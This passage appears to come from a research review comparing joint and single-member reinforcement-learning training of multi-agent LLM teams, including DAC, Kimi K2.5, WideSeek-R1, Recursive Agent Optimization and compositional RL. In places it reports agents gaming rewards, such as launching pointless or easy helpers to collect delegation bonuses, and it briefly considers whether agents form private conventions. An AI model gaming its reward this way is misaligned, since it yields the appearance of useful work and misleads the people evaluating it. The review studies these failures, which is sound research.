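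Hong and colleagues did not test a separately trained sub-agent. Their frozen sub-agent had completed only the first stage of training, so the co-trained one had more practice at hard searches as well as a chance to adapt to the lead. A sub-agent could get that practice by training with a frozen lead, with the quality mark as its reward. Pairing it with a lead that had trained with a frozen sub-agent would show whether the two need to learn at the same time.

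The published examples do not settle this either, because they compare the team before and after training. In one example, the team had to find where the clownfish, a popular pet, had turned up outside its native range. Before training, the lead asked for clownfish records without mentioning that pet owners had released the fish. After training, it included this detail and the team found the right zip code. In the other example, the lead learned to send a Rubik's cube puzzle to the reasoning tool instead of the web. Training the lead alone could produce both changes.

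*MrlX* also reports that training a model doctor together with a simulated patient led to higher reward than training the doctor alone. The reward may be higher because the doctor asks better questions or because the patient has become easier to interview. Testing the co-trained doctor on the original patient would distinguish between these explanations.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares lead-only and joint training with better controls. The lead agent can send out up to 16 sub-agents per run, all of which share its weights. The model has 124 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion at a time. Every version started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on the same questions. The test is BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online. The last column counts sequential tool calls, including only the longest branch when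 several sub-agents work in parallel.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned start | 72.50 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 403 |
| Lead only | 70.39 | 27.4 | 11.2 | 422 |
| Both roles, same credit for all | 71.00 | 21.2 | 13.8 | 323 |
| Both roles, filtered credit | 73.49 | 31.5 | 9.9 | 244 |

When every agent received the same credit, joint training beat training only the lead agent by 0.6 points on BrowseComp, but both trained versions scored below the starting model. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so one standard error is about 1.3 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

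Joint training did better with filtered credit. A judge model given the right answer labels each sub-agent report as helpful, harmful or neutral. A helpful report receives no penalty when the team fails, and a harmful one receives no reward when the team succeeds. Neutral reports receive the team's usual signal. This version scored 3.1 points higher than lead-only training and 1 point higher than the starting model, and it took 39% fewer steps than the starting model.

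The 3.1-point lead has two other possible causes. The filtered run lasted 60 updates and the others about 35, so Wu and colleagues had more checkpoints to choose from. They also warn that lead-only training can cause a mismatch when the updated weights are used for both roles at test time, but it is unclear whether this happened in their lead-only run. Reinforcement learning added much less accuracy than the earlier fine-tuning, which raised the original model's score with sub-agents from 58.0% to 72.5%.

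Joint training can also improve one role while damaging the other. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026) trained one model both to lead the search of a high-resolution image and to read small tiles of it. Accuracy was 84.50% with the starting model in both roles. Using the jointly trained weights only for the tile reader gave 85.88%, a gain within the noise. Using them for the lead too cut accuracy by 3.88 points, to 82.00%, because the trained lead often hit its step or context limit before finishing. This was a single run, but it shows how a team's total score can hide useful learning by one member.

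The results are more favourable to joint training in systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026), training both the model that ranks the documents and the model that writes the answer gave higher scores on all four test sets than training either one alone. As with M-GRPO, the co-trained team has one more trained member than the teams it is compared with, so the gain includes the effect of that extra training as well as any benefit from the models adapting to each other.

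### DAC's two rewards

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) studied a simpler team for questions with short factual answers. In its method, DAC, a searcher sends up to four queries to a copy of Wikipedia, receives three passages for each, and decides when to stop. A generator reads the question and the passages, but not the searcher's reasoning, and answers or abstains by writing "unknown". In the main experiments, both roles share one model and differ only in their prompts.

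Let $s=1$ if the evidence is sufficient to answer the question, $v=1$ if the generator abstains, and $a=1$ if its answer is correct, with each value 0 otherwise. The rewards for the searcher and the generator are

$$r_S=s(1-v),\qquad r_G=s\,a+(1-s)\,v.$$

These give five cases:

| Evidence | Generator's response | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
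| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Any answer | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 1 |

The searcher's reward does not fall when the generator misreads good evidence, and the generator can still get a reward after a bad search. Neither gets a reward if the generator abstains when the evidence is sufficient. The searcher therefore learns to find evidence that the current generator will accept, and the generator learns to accept evidence it can use.

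The check for sufficiency is crude. Evidence counts as sufficient if any passage contains the reference answer or if the generator's answer matches it. A passage may contain the reference answer by coincidence, and if the generator answers correctly from memory, both agents receive a reward even if the search found nothing useful.

DAC also rewards individual searches. After each search, it runs the generator on the evidence collected so far and gives the search the resulting change in the searcher's reward. Suppose the first search finds nothing, the second finds enough for the generator to answer, and the third adds confusing passages that make the generator abstain. The searcher's reward is 0 after the first search, 1 after the second and 0 after the third, so the searches receive 0, +1 and −1.

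Abstaining can become too attractive. Suppose a set of passages has probability $q$ of being sufficient, and the generator answers correctly with probability $c$ when it is. Answering pays $qc$ on average and abstaining pays $1-q$, so answering is better only when

$$q>\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

A generator that gets half its answers right on sufficient evidence should answer only if the evidence is more than two-thirds likely to be sufficient. If it abstains whenever the evidence is messy, it never earns a reward for using such evidence. Park, Cho and Lee therefore add three irrelevant or weakly related passages to sufficient evidence and train the generator further on these harder cases. Without this extra training, average accuracy fell by 2.6 points, even though the generator had to answer every question at test time.

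### Where DAC's gain comes from

The main baseline is Search-R1, a model trained alone that searches and answers in one continuous run. Park, Cho and Lee tested four versions of it and used the best for each base model, which slightly favours the baseline. The table gives exact match, the percentage of answers with the same wording as a reference answer, averaged over seven sets of questions. In the middle row, DAC's generator answers using Search-R1's evidence.

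| Set-up | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Search-R1's evidence, DAC's generator | 41.0 | 46.8 |
| DAC | 42.3 | 47.2 |

DAC leads by 2.7 points with the older base model and 1.6 with the newer one. Better use of the same evidence accounts for 1.4 and 1.2 points of these leads, and better searching accounts for the rest. When a language model judged the answers instead, the leads were 3.7 and 1.6 points, so the gain does not come only from how the answers are worded.

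Neither comparison includes the same-structure control, in which one copy of Search-R1's model searches and a fresh copy answers from the passages. This team might do better than Search-R1 because the second copy starts without the first's mistaken reasoning, or worse because it also lacks the first's useful reasoning.

The baselines include S3, which trains a searcher for a frozen generator. It scored only 14.0% and 21.4% by exact match, mostly because its answers were worded differently from the reference answers. The language-model judge accepted 48.9% and 48.8% of them, compared with 52.7% and 57.4% for DAC. S3's searcher barely improved during training in this rerun, so the gap is weak evidence of what training only one member can achieve.

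Without DAC's particular rewards, joint training did no better than Search-R1. When Park, Cho and Lee rewarded the searcher for a correct final answer, the average on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2 to 45.6, the same as Search-R1's. When they rewarded it only for sufficient evidence, the average fell to 45.0. Much of that second drop came from Bamboogle, where the score fell by 8.8 points, equivalent to 11 of its 125 questions. The average drop on the other six sets was about 1.2 points.

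The two simpler rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding search alone quickly improved the evidence, but the generator's accuracy on questions where search succeeded hardly rose, so search improved faster than the generator's ability to use what it found. Rewarding the final answer kept this accuracy high, but search improved more slowly. DAC improved search and the generator's accuracy together.

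In runs that trained only small adapters, giving each role its own adapter instead of a shared one raised the average slightly, from 38.5 to 39.8 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.2 to 46.6 on Qwen3-8B. The shared adapter had twice the rank of each separate one, so total capacity was similar, but the learning rates differed. The shared version did better early in training and the separate ones did better later, which is consistent with the two roles first helping and then hindering each other when they share weights. Without a test that swaps the two adapters between roles, it is unclear how specialised they became.

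After joint training on Qwen3-8B, training the generator alone for about 100 more steps, with no option to abstain, also raised the average, by 0.7 points. The generator could therefore still improve without a searcher learning alongside it.

### Pairing searchers and generators from different stages

To test how the two roles develop, Park, Cho and Lee saved the model at several points in training and gave the evidence found by each saved searcher to every saved generator. The generator had to answer every question, and they measured its accuracy on questions where the search had succeeded.

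Later generators were more accurate on the same evidence. When the generator was held fixed, accuracy was lower with evidence from later searchers. Later searchers also succeed on harder questions, which can lower accuracy even if the searcher is improving. Suppose an early searcher finds evidence for 100 questions and the generator answers 80 of them correctly. A later searcher finds evidence for the same 100 and for 40 harder ones, and the generator answers 82 of the original questions and 16 of the harder ones correctly. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, although the generator does better on the original questions.

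To remove this effect, Park, Cho and Lee repeated the test using only questions on which every saved version of the searcher had succeeded. On these questions, evidence from later versions gave accuracy at least as high as evidence from earlier ones. The searcher had begun to succeed on harder questions without its evidence for easier ones becoming less useful.

The ordering by stage was weaker with the other two rewards. When the searcher was rewarded for correct final answers, the ordering was partly visible across all successfully searched questions but mostly disappeared on the fixed set. When it was rewarded only for sufficient evidence, the ordering was weak in both tests. This supports the view that DAC's rewards coordinate the two roles, with harder questions arriving as the generator becomes able to answer them.

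In a second test, Park, Cho and Lee took questions where the generator had abstained despite having sufficient evidence. They kept that generator and gave it evidence that later searchers had retrieved for the same questions. It abstained less and answered correctly more often, and the effect grew with later searchers. Some improvement would occur even without learning, because they selected cases where the first attempt had failed, and a second search by the same searcher might have succeeded. The growth over later stages is better evidence that the searcher learned to retrieve what the generator could use.

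Later generators did better with evidence from searchers at every stage. If the two agents had developed a convention that kept changing, those from the same stage should work best together, so an early searcher's evidence should suit an early generator better than a late one. The pattern would also appear if each agent were just becoming more competent, so none of these results show that the two roles depend on each other.

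The test also cannot rule out a convention that formed early and persisted. All the saved models come from one training run, so later searchers and generators would both have inherited it. Detecting it would require pairing them with partners from other training runs. Giving DAC's generator Search-R1's evidence instead of DAC's own is close to such a test for the generator, and it lowered the score on Qwen3-8B by only 0.4 points. DAC's searcher also has little opportunity to develop a private code, because it can communicate only through the passages it chooses.

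Joint training may make a generator less dependent on the model that selects or ranks its passages. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the generator learned to ignore irrelevant passages, so the team still did well when the model selecting them received no training. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* found that a co-trained generator relied less on the exact ranking of its documents, so further improvements to the ranking model brought smaller gains.

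## Large models and large teams: Kimi K2.5 and WideSeek-R1

Developers can scale up a team by using larger models, adding more agents, or spending more computation on training. The clearest published example of team training at industrial scale is Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, but its developer trained only the lead agent. Two smaller projects, WideSeek-R1 and Recursive Agent Optimization, trained the lead agent and its helpers together, using models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters respectively.

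### How Kimi K2.5 learned to direct other agents

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them for each token. In its team mode, Agent Swarm, an orchestrator divides a task into parts, creates a sub-agent for each part and combines the results. During training, the sub-agents ran on earlier versions of the model with fixed weights. The optimiser updated only the orchestrator and treated a sub-agent's report like any other tool result.

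Moonshot says it froze the sub-agents because credit assignment is difficult and training all the agents at once is unstable. Both reasons are plausible, but the report shows no co-trained run that failed for either one, so they explain a design choice and are not findings. Freezing also made it easy to save computation, since the orchestrator could be trained with small sub-agents before moving on to larger ones.

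The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r=\lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tends to settle into doing all the work itself. That bonus alone would encourage it to launch sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards the share of sub-agents that finish their assigned tasks. The last term scores the final result. Moonshot reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for the result.

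Moonshot also limited each run by its *critical steps*, a measure of how long the team takes when sub-agents work side by side:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big).$$

Here $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number taken by the $i$-th sub-agent it launches in that stage. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to launch three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to write the answer. The team takes 54 steps, of which 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 are critical. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 15 steps cuts the critical steps to 17 and leaves the total at 54. The orchestrator gains nothing by adding another sub-agent with a short, pointless task, but it also gets no penalty for the extra steps, because the number of critical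 steps stays the same.

The training tasks included broad searches, long documents and bulk downloads that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel.

### What the swarm added to a single agent

The table compares the swarm with the same model working alone. WideSearch tasks require collecting large tables of facts from the web. The score, item F1, combines the share of returned cells that are correct with the share of required cells that the agent found. The last row shows results on Moonshot's own test.

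| Test | One agent (%) | One agent that can clear its history (%) | Agent Swarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not given | 79.0 |
| In-house swarm test | 41.6 | not given | 58.3 |

Most of the swarm's 17.8-point lead on BrowseComp comes from the single agent running out of context. In the plain single-agent test, a question counted as a failure if the agent's searches outgrew its 256,000-token context window. When Moonshot let the agent discard its history at a set length and continue, its score rose to 74.9%. The swarm's remaining lead of 3.5 points is about twice its standard error. The single agent could not discard its history on WideSearch, so part of the swarm's 6.3-point lead there may have the same cause. Moonshot designed the in-house test around tasks that suit parallel work.

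The time saving is more convincing. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, with the largest saving at the highest target score. But parallel work would save time even with an untrained orchestrator, and Moonshot published no scores for an untrained one. Accuracy and parallelism rose together during training, which suggests that training helped, but the training curves don't show whether the gain came from better delegation or better use of tools.

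In Kimi K2.5, therefore, one member was trained while its partners stayed frozen. The results show that this can work with a very large model, but they include no test of whether also updating the sub-agents would have raised or lowered the score.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested K2.5 as an orchestrator of other companies' models. The ten orchestrators chose sub-agents from the same pool of smaller models, but could not use tools themselves or see all of the task's material. K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but averaged 32.8 over eight tasks, against 50.5 for GPT-5.4 and about 40 for three other open models. On a task built from WideSearch, it scored 12.1, against 29 to 35 for those three. It did better at tracing the causes of system failures and in a treasure-hunt game, where only GPT-5.4 beat it.

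K2.5's orchestrator still worked in parallel when paired with different sub-agents, but often no longer benefited from it. This may be because the sub-agents were unfamiliar, or because the orchestrator was barred from calling tools directly, which it could do during training. Running K2.5 with its own sub-agents under the same rules would separate the two explanations.

According to Zhang, Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6, which also has a preview feature for coordinating agents from different makers. Zhang treats these figures as limits on what the products can run, not as a verified account of training.

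### WideSeek-R1 trains the lead and its helpers

*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) trains the lead agent and sub-agents together, which Moonshot avoided. Both roles use the same weights, starting from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The lead agent's only tool launches up to ten sub-agents at a time, and these search and read pages. Every agent in a run gets the same advantage, based on the team's final answer. Moonshot had worried that this credit signal was too crude, but training was stable enough to produce a large gain.

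Xu and colleagues also trained a single agent on the same data with the same search tools and gave it up to 50 turns. The table shows average scores in percent. Row F1 is stricter than item F1 because it counts whole rows of the requested table. The last column shows the average score across seven sets of ordinary factual questions.

| Set-up | WideSearch, item F1 | WideSearch, row F1 | Factual questions |
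|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 20.1 | 3.0 | 48.3 |
| One solo-trained model | 28.1 | 6.5 | 57.0 |
| Untrained team | 31.2 | 8.4 | 51.3 |
| Co-trained team | 40.0 | 15.3 | 59.0 |

The co-trained team beats the solo-trained model by 11.9 points on item F1. But the untrained team beats the untrained model by 11.1, so the workflow could account for nearly all of that gap. Training added 8.0 points to the single agent and 8.8 to the team. If solo training helped the team as much as it helps a model working alone, a team with solo-trained models in both roles would score about 39%, within a point of the co-trained team. By the same estimate, it would score 60% on the factual questions, a point above the co-trained team.

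The row F1 results are less clear. Training added 6.9 points to the team's score and 3.5 to the single agent's, but the single agent started so low that its score more than doubled, while the team's rose by a factor of 1.8. All of these estimates are rough, because a model trained alone has never written instructions for a helper and might do it badly. Xu and colleagues could have put their solo-trained model in the team, but did not.

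Xu and colleagues tested mixed teams, with the trained weights in one role and the original Qwen3 in the other. Training either role raised item F1 by a similar amount, and training both raised it most. For whole rows, training the sub-agents helped more than training the lead. They conclude that joint optimisation is necessary for the best performance. The test shows that both roles need training, but it can't show whether they need to be trained together, because all the trained weights came from the joint run.

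In MALT and TRACER, a partly trained team could do worse than a wholly untrained one. In WideSeek-R1, by contrast, each trained role helped even when its partner was untrained, so much of what the lead and sub-agents learned did not depend on the other being trained too.

### Recursive Agent Optimization trains every level

Most work on trained delegation stops at one level of helpers, according to *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026). Xu and colleagues stopped there because letting sub-agents create their own sub-agents had severely destabilised training. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues successfully trained agents that do this. Each agent writes Python code and can call a function that starts a fresh copy of itself on a smaller task. That copy can do the same, which produces a tree of agents that share one set of weights.

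The difference may lie in the reward. Each agent in the tree earns

$$R=s+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}s_c,$$

where $s$ is its success on its own task and $s_c$ is the success of the $c$-th of the $n$ helpers it started. With $\lambda=0.4$, an agent that solves its task and has one of its two helpers succeed earns $1+0.4\times 0.5=1.2$. The scores for subtasks come from a program where one can check them and from a language model elsewhere. In two of the three experiments the base model already delegated enough, so Gandhi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero and rewarded each agent only for its own task.

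A second change balances the influence of each level on training. A run may have one agent at the top and dozens at the bottom, and the bottom agents would otherwise dominate the updates. Gandhi and colleagues give each level the same total weight, so in a two-level tree the top agent supplies half of the training signal. WideSeek-R1 averages over all agents in a run, which stops large runs from outweighing small ones but leaves the lead agent with only an eleventh of the weight when it has ten sub-agents.

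Both changes mattered in a test on crafting problems, where an agent must make an item from ingredients that may themselves need making. With both, the model solved 89% of the problems. Giving every agent the top agent's reward lowered this to 79%, removing the weighting lowered it to 75%, and doing both lowered it to 61%. This supports Moonshot's concern about credit, but it also shows a remedy other than freezing the helpers. That remedy is harder to apply where the subtasks have no reliable score.

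The bonus for delegation can also harm training. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful helpers rather than the proportion that succeeded, the model learned to launch many helpers on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps.

The main results compare the recursive agent with a single agent trained on the same kind of task. The times are averages over problems that both agents at least partly solved.

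| Test | Parameters | Single agent (%) | Recursive agent (%) | Single agent, seconds | Recursive agent, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, all levels | 4 billion | 73 | 96 | 36 | 20 |
| Crafting, hard problems | 4 billion | 20 | 88 | 180 | 73 |
| Long game transcripts (Oolong-Real) | 30 billion | 20 | 32 | 13 | 175 |
| Web research (DeepDive) | 4 billion | 24 | 40 | 13 | 233 |

Training on the crafting task included only problems of medium difficulty. The hard problems fit in the single agent's context, but it still failed at most of them. The recursive agent split them into smaller problems, sometimes over more levels than it had used in training. When Gandhi and colleagues cut the context to 8,000 tokens, the single agent's overall score fell to 24%, while the recursive agent's stayed at 95%.

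Even here, joint training may not explain the gain. The subtasks of a hard crafting problem are easier crafting problems, and the solo-trained model solved 97% of the easy ones. If a hard problem were correctly split into four independent easy ones, that model would solve all four about 89% of the time ($0.97^4$), matching the recursive agent. Solo training had already taught the model most of what it needed to solve the subtasks, so the skill it lacked was delegation. Training only the top agent, or giving the solo-trained model a fixed rule for splitting problems, would show how much more there was to learn.

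The team's wins on the other two tests have more ordinary explanations. The game transcripts run to at least 55,000 tokens, but the training service allowed only 32,000, so the single agent never learned to read a whole document and relied on searching for strings. It kept doing this at test time, when the limit was 256,000. On web research, the recursive agent solved 20 of 50 problems and the single agent solved 12. But on the problems both solved, the recursive agent took 121 steps and the single agent took 5, so a vote over many single-agent attempts would have been a fairer comparison.

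### Statements about training and statements about products

Other laboratories also run large teams, though running a team is different from training one. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents at Anthropic that used general tools and a shared database to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) that one lead agent directed 999 helpers and, within ten minutes, had built its own database tables for assigning tasks and recording results. Near the end, it moved about 750 helpers to the hardest remaining part, which they broke into 2,418 subtasks.

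Anthropic's earlier version of the proof took dozens of agents 11 days and about three times as many output tokens. That difference doesn't measure the effect of a larger team, because the second team used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the first attempt. Neither run compares a jointly trained model with one trained alone, so neither is evidence for or against joint training.

Two 2026 studies describe how already trained models work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reports that the company's agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with clear inputs and outputs, and struggle when they meet as long-lived peers with no hierarchy. The teams in this section all have the first structure. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, by Kim and Liu at Google, evaluated 180 arrangements of agents and found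 that teams helped greatly on tasks that split into parallel parts but did worse on sequential ones.

As of May 2026, there was little public information about how Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were trained. In a table comparing systems that delegate, Gandhi and colleagues put question marks for both systems under reinforcement learning and joint training, which agrees with Zhang's reading of the public documents.

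### Evidence for each kind of scale

The largest jointly trained system with a useful comparison is Wu and colleagues' 124-billion-parameter search team, where joint training did slightly better than training only the lead agent. Recursive Agent Optimization used its 4- and 30-billion-parameter models on different tasks, so its results can't establish a trend with model size. Below 8 billion parameters, the trend depends on the task and the workflow. A better model can also matter far more than a trained team. K2.5 working alone scored 72.7% on WideSearch, compared with 40.0% for the co-trained team of 4-billion-parameter agents, although the two had different tools.

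Xu and colleagues ran the only direct test of the number of agents, fixing the number of turns and varying how many sub-agents worked in parallel. The untrained team improved at first, then declined when it reached ten sub-agents. The co-trained team kept improving up to ten, the largest number tested, so the gain from training was still growing at that point. Xu and colleagues suggest that conflicting reports overwhelm an untrained lead agent. Ten was also the limit during training, so the result may not extend to larger teams. A solo-trained model might also have coped with ten reports just as well.

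More agents also save time only when their tasks can run in parallel. In the crafting problems, 84% of the recursive agent's calls to helpers ran in parallel. In web research, where each search depends on the last, fewer than 2% did, which is why the recursive agent was 18 times slower there.

The evidence on training compute is the weakest. WideSeek-R1 needed about 3,000 hours on H100 graphics processors to train a model of only 4 billion parameters, and nearly 90% of each training step went to running the team. Xu and colleagues matched the data for their team and their single agent, and Gandhi and colleagues plotted learning against training steps. Equal data or equal steps may not mean equal compute, because a team run can generate far more text than a single-agent run on the same problem. Recursive agents learned faster per step, but whether they learn faster per unit of compute is unknown.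 The answer will matter more as teams grow, and Gandhi and colleagues already ask how to train teams whose full runs take too much compute to complete.

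## One member trained inside a fixed team: compositional reinforcement learning

Moonshot trained only Kimi K2.5's orchestrator and kept its sub-agents frozen. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) trained one ordinary member of a team of four and kept the other three frozen. (This is not the Feng of *Dr. MAS*.) As a same-structure control, they also trained the same model alone and then put it into the same team. The teammates and workflow are the same in both cases, so only that member's training differs.

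### How much a model adds to a team

Feng and colleagues call a model's contribution to a team its *compositional strength*. They define it as the model's Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. Build the team one model at a time, note how much the score rises when model $i$ joins, and average over every possible order. If the full team has $n$ models and $v(S)$ is the score of a team made up of the models in $S$, this gives

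$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the models in $S$ come before $i$.

In an invented example, models A and B each solve 60% of the problems alone, mostly the same ones. Model C solves only 42%, but many of these are ones A and B miss. A and B together solve 63%, either of them with C solves 75%, and all three solve 78%. There are six orders in which the models can join the team. A adds 60 points in the two orders where it comes first, 33 points when it joins C alone, and 3 points in the other three. Its Shapley value is the average, $(60+60+33+3+3+3)/6=27$. C adds 42 points in two orders and 15 in the other four, for a value of 24.

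An exact calculation needs the score of every possible sub-team, which means 256 of them for eight models. Feng and colleagues instead measured how far the full team's score drops when one model leaves, which takes only nine evaluations for the same eight models. The example shows what this shortcut can do:

| Model | Score alone | Shapley value | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 27 | 3 |
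| B | 60 | 27 | 3 |
| C | 42 | 24 | 15 |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders because B makes up for the loss of A. The measures also disagree on real models, but less sharply. In a pool of four models with about 7 billion parameters each, the drop correlated at 0.66 with the exact Shapley value, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.42.

Feng and colleagues then measured the drop for models from five pools, using 12 workflows and 12 datasets. They grouped the workflows into three types, giving 15 combinations of pool and type. In 12 of the 15, the score a model got working alone had no statistically significant relation to its contribution. In the other three, the rank correlation was at most 0.29 in absolute value. The relation was not significant in any of the three pools of larger or more capable general-purpose models, one of which consisted of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5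 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8.

Solo skill may still matter to a team. Part of a model's Shapley value comes from its own score (20 of A's 27 points come from the orders in which it joins first). The shortcut leaves that part out, so exact values would probably have followed solo skill more closely. Each correlation also mixes several datasets. On an easy dataset, every model scores well and none adds much, which lowers the correlation even if the better model contributes more on each dataset. The significance test shuffles results only within each model, so it does not directly compare models.

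Still, other work finds that working with a partner is partly a separate skill from working alone. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, a 2025 study of models that continue another model's reasoning, the ability to recover from a misleading start was largely unrelated to benchmark scores, and the model that did best at mathematics alone was second worst at recovering. Advice from a capable partner can even lower a model's score. In *AdviSD* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.5% alone on a test of telecom customer service, but 83.6% with advice from an untrained second copy of itself.

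*MECoBench* (2026) found a positive correlation between models' solo scores and their scores in two-agent tasks. This is compatible with the result of Feng and colleagues, because *MECoBench* measures how well the pair does rather than how much one member adds. Models A and B in the example would score fairly well as a pair, even though each adds only 3 points to the other's score.

### Rewarding one member for the team's answer

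In the second experiment, the trained member is Qwen 3.6 27B, and training updates all of its weights. Its three frozen teammates are gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Feng and colleagues describe all three as larger than the trained member. Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion parameters, but NVIDIA (2026) lists only 3 billion as active at a time.

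*Compositional reinforcement learning*, or C-RL, gives every output of the trained member the score of the team's final answer. The member can therefore earn a full reward for a wrong answer if the team recovers, and nothing for a right answer that the team ignores. Feng and colleagues used three workflows:

- **LLM-Blender.** Every model writes an answer, a ranker orders the answers, and a fuser combines the top three.
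- **Debate.** The four models debate for two rounds.
- **SLM-MUX.** Each model answers three times without seeing the others' work, and the workflow picks the answer of the model that agrees with itself most often. As *SLM-MUX* (2025) describes, a tie goes to the model with the best accuracy on a validation set.

To reward the member for its contribution, the trainer would subtract $b$, the score the three teammates get on the same question without it. Measuring $b$ would take extra runs of the smaller team, but GRPO makes them unnecessary. Suppose the full team answers one question $K$ times, with scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$ and mean $\bar R$. The advantage of run $j$, before dividing by the spread, is

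$$\begin{aligned}A_j&=(R_j-b)-\frac1K\sum_{l=1}^{K}(R_l-b)\\&=R_j-b-\bar R+b=R_j-\bar R.\end{aligned}$$

If four runs score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the teammates alone would average 0.9, the contributions are 0.1, 0.1, −0.9 and −0.9. Their mean is −0.4, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the same as with $b=0$. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the spread either.

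C-RL is therefore ordinary GRPO with one trainable member and the team's score as the reward. The Shapley value motivates this reward but does not change the training. Feng and colleagues say the cancellation depends on keeping the teammates frozen. But the algebra only requires $b$ to be the same for every run in the group, which would also be true if each teammate were learning with its own weights. Every member's $b$ would then cancel, leaving them all with the same reward and the usual credit assignment problem.

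Some of that problem remains even with one learner, because the teammates' answers vary from run to run and the trained member can earn a reward when a teammate happens to do well. Each update averages over eight questions, with eight team runs per question. A full training run takes about 30 hours on 24 H100 graphics processors.

### The gain over solo training

Feng and colleagues trained a separate C-RL model for each combination of three workflows and eight tasks. For comparison, they trained two models alone on each task, one with GRPO and one with its variant DAPO, using the same learning rate and length limits. They also tried an untrained member whose prompt described the team, and a member fine-tuned to imitate its own outputs from successful team runs. The table gives average gains over the untrained member, in percentage points.

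| Member | Gain alone | Gain in LLM-Blender | Gain in debate | Gain in SLM-MUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-trained, GRPO | +4.1 | +1.6 | +2.9 | +1.1 |
| Solo-trained, DAPO | +3.6 | +1.6 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Untrained, told about the team | +1.4 | +1.7 | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| Imitates successful team runs | +4.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| C-RL | +6.3, +6.0 and +3.8 | +4.8 | +4.0 | +5.4 |

(C-RL has three gains alone because each workflow produced its own set of models.)

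C-RL raised the team's average by 4.0 to 5.4 points over the untrained member, but by only 1.1 to 3.6 points over the best alternative. The second figure is a better measure of the benefit of training inside the team, because the first includes gains that solo training would also have produced. Solo training accounted for 2.9 of the 4.0 points in debate and about a third of the gain in the other two workflows.

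Part of C-RL's lead over solo training may still come from practice in a role, since its debater revises its answers throughout training and a solo-trained model never does. It is unclear whether the trained member in LLM-Blender also acts as the fuser. If it does, it practices writing the team's final answer under C-RL but not under solo training.

The next table shows the results for SLM-MUX, where C-RL had its largest lead. Scores are percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. GPQA-Diamond, TheoremQA and ChemBench test science and mathematics, CulturalBench-Hard tests cultural knowledge, and MMLU-ProX has multiple-choice questions in many languages. The other three tasks are to write faster code for graphics processors (KernelBench), design drug molecules (SMDD-Bench) and rank genes by their effect in an experiment (AssayBench).

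| Task | Test items | Untrained | Solo, GRPO | Solo, DAPO | C-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 99 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 86.9 | 87.9 (80.8–93.9) |
| TheoremQA | 400 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 65.0 | 67.2 (62.5–71.8) |
| KernelBench | 125 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 11.2 | 20.1 (13.6–27.2) |
| SMDD-Bench | 137 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 (72.3–86.1) |
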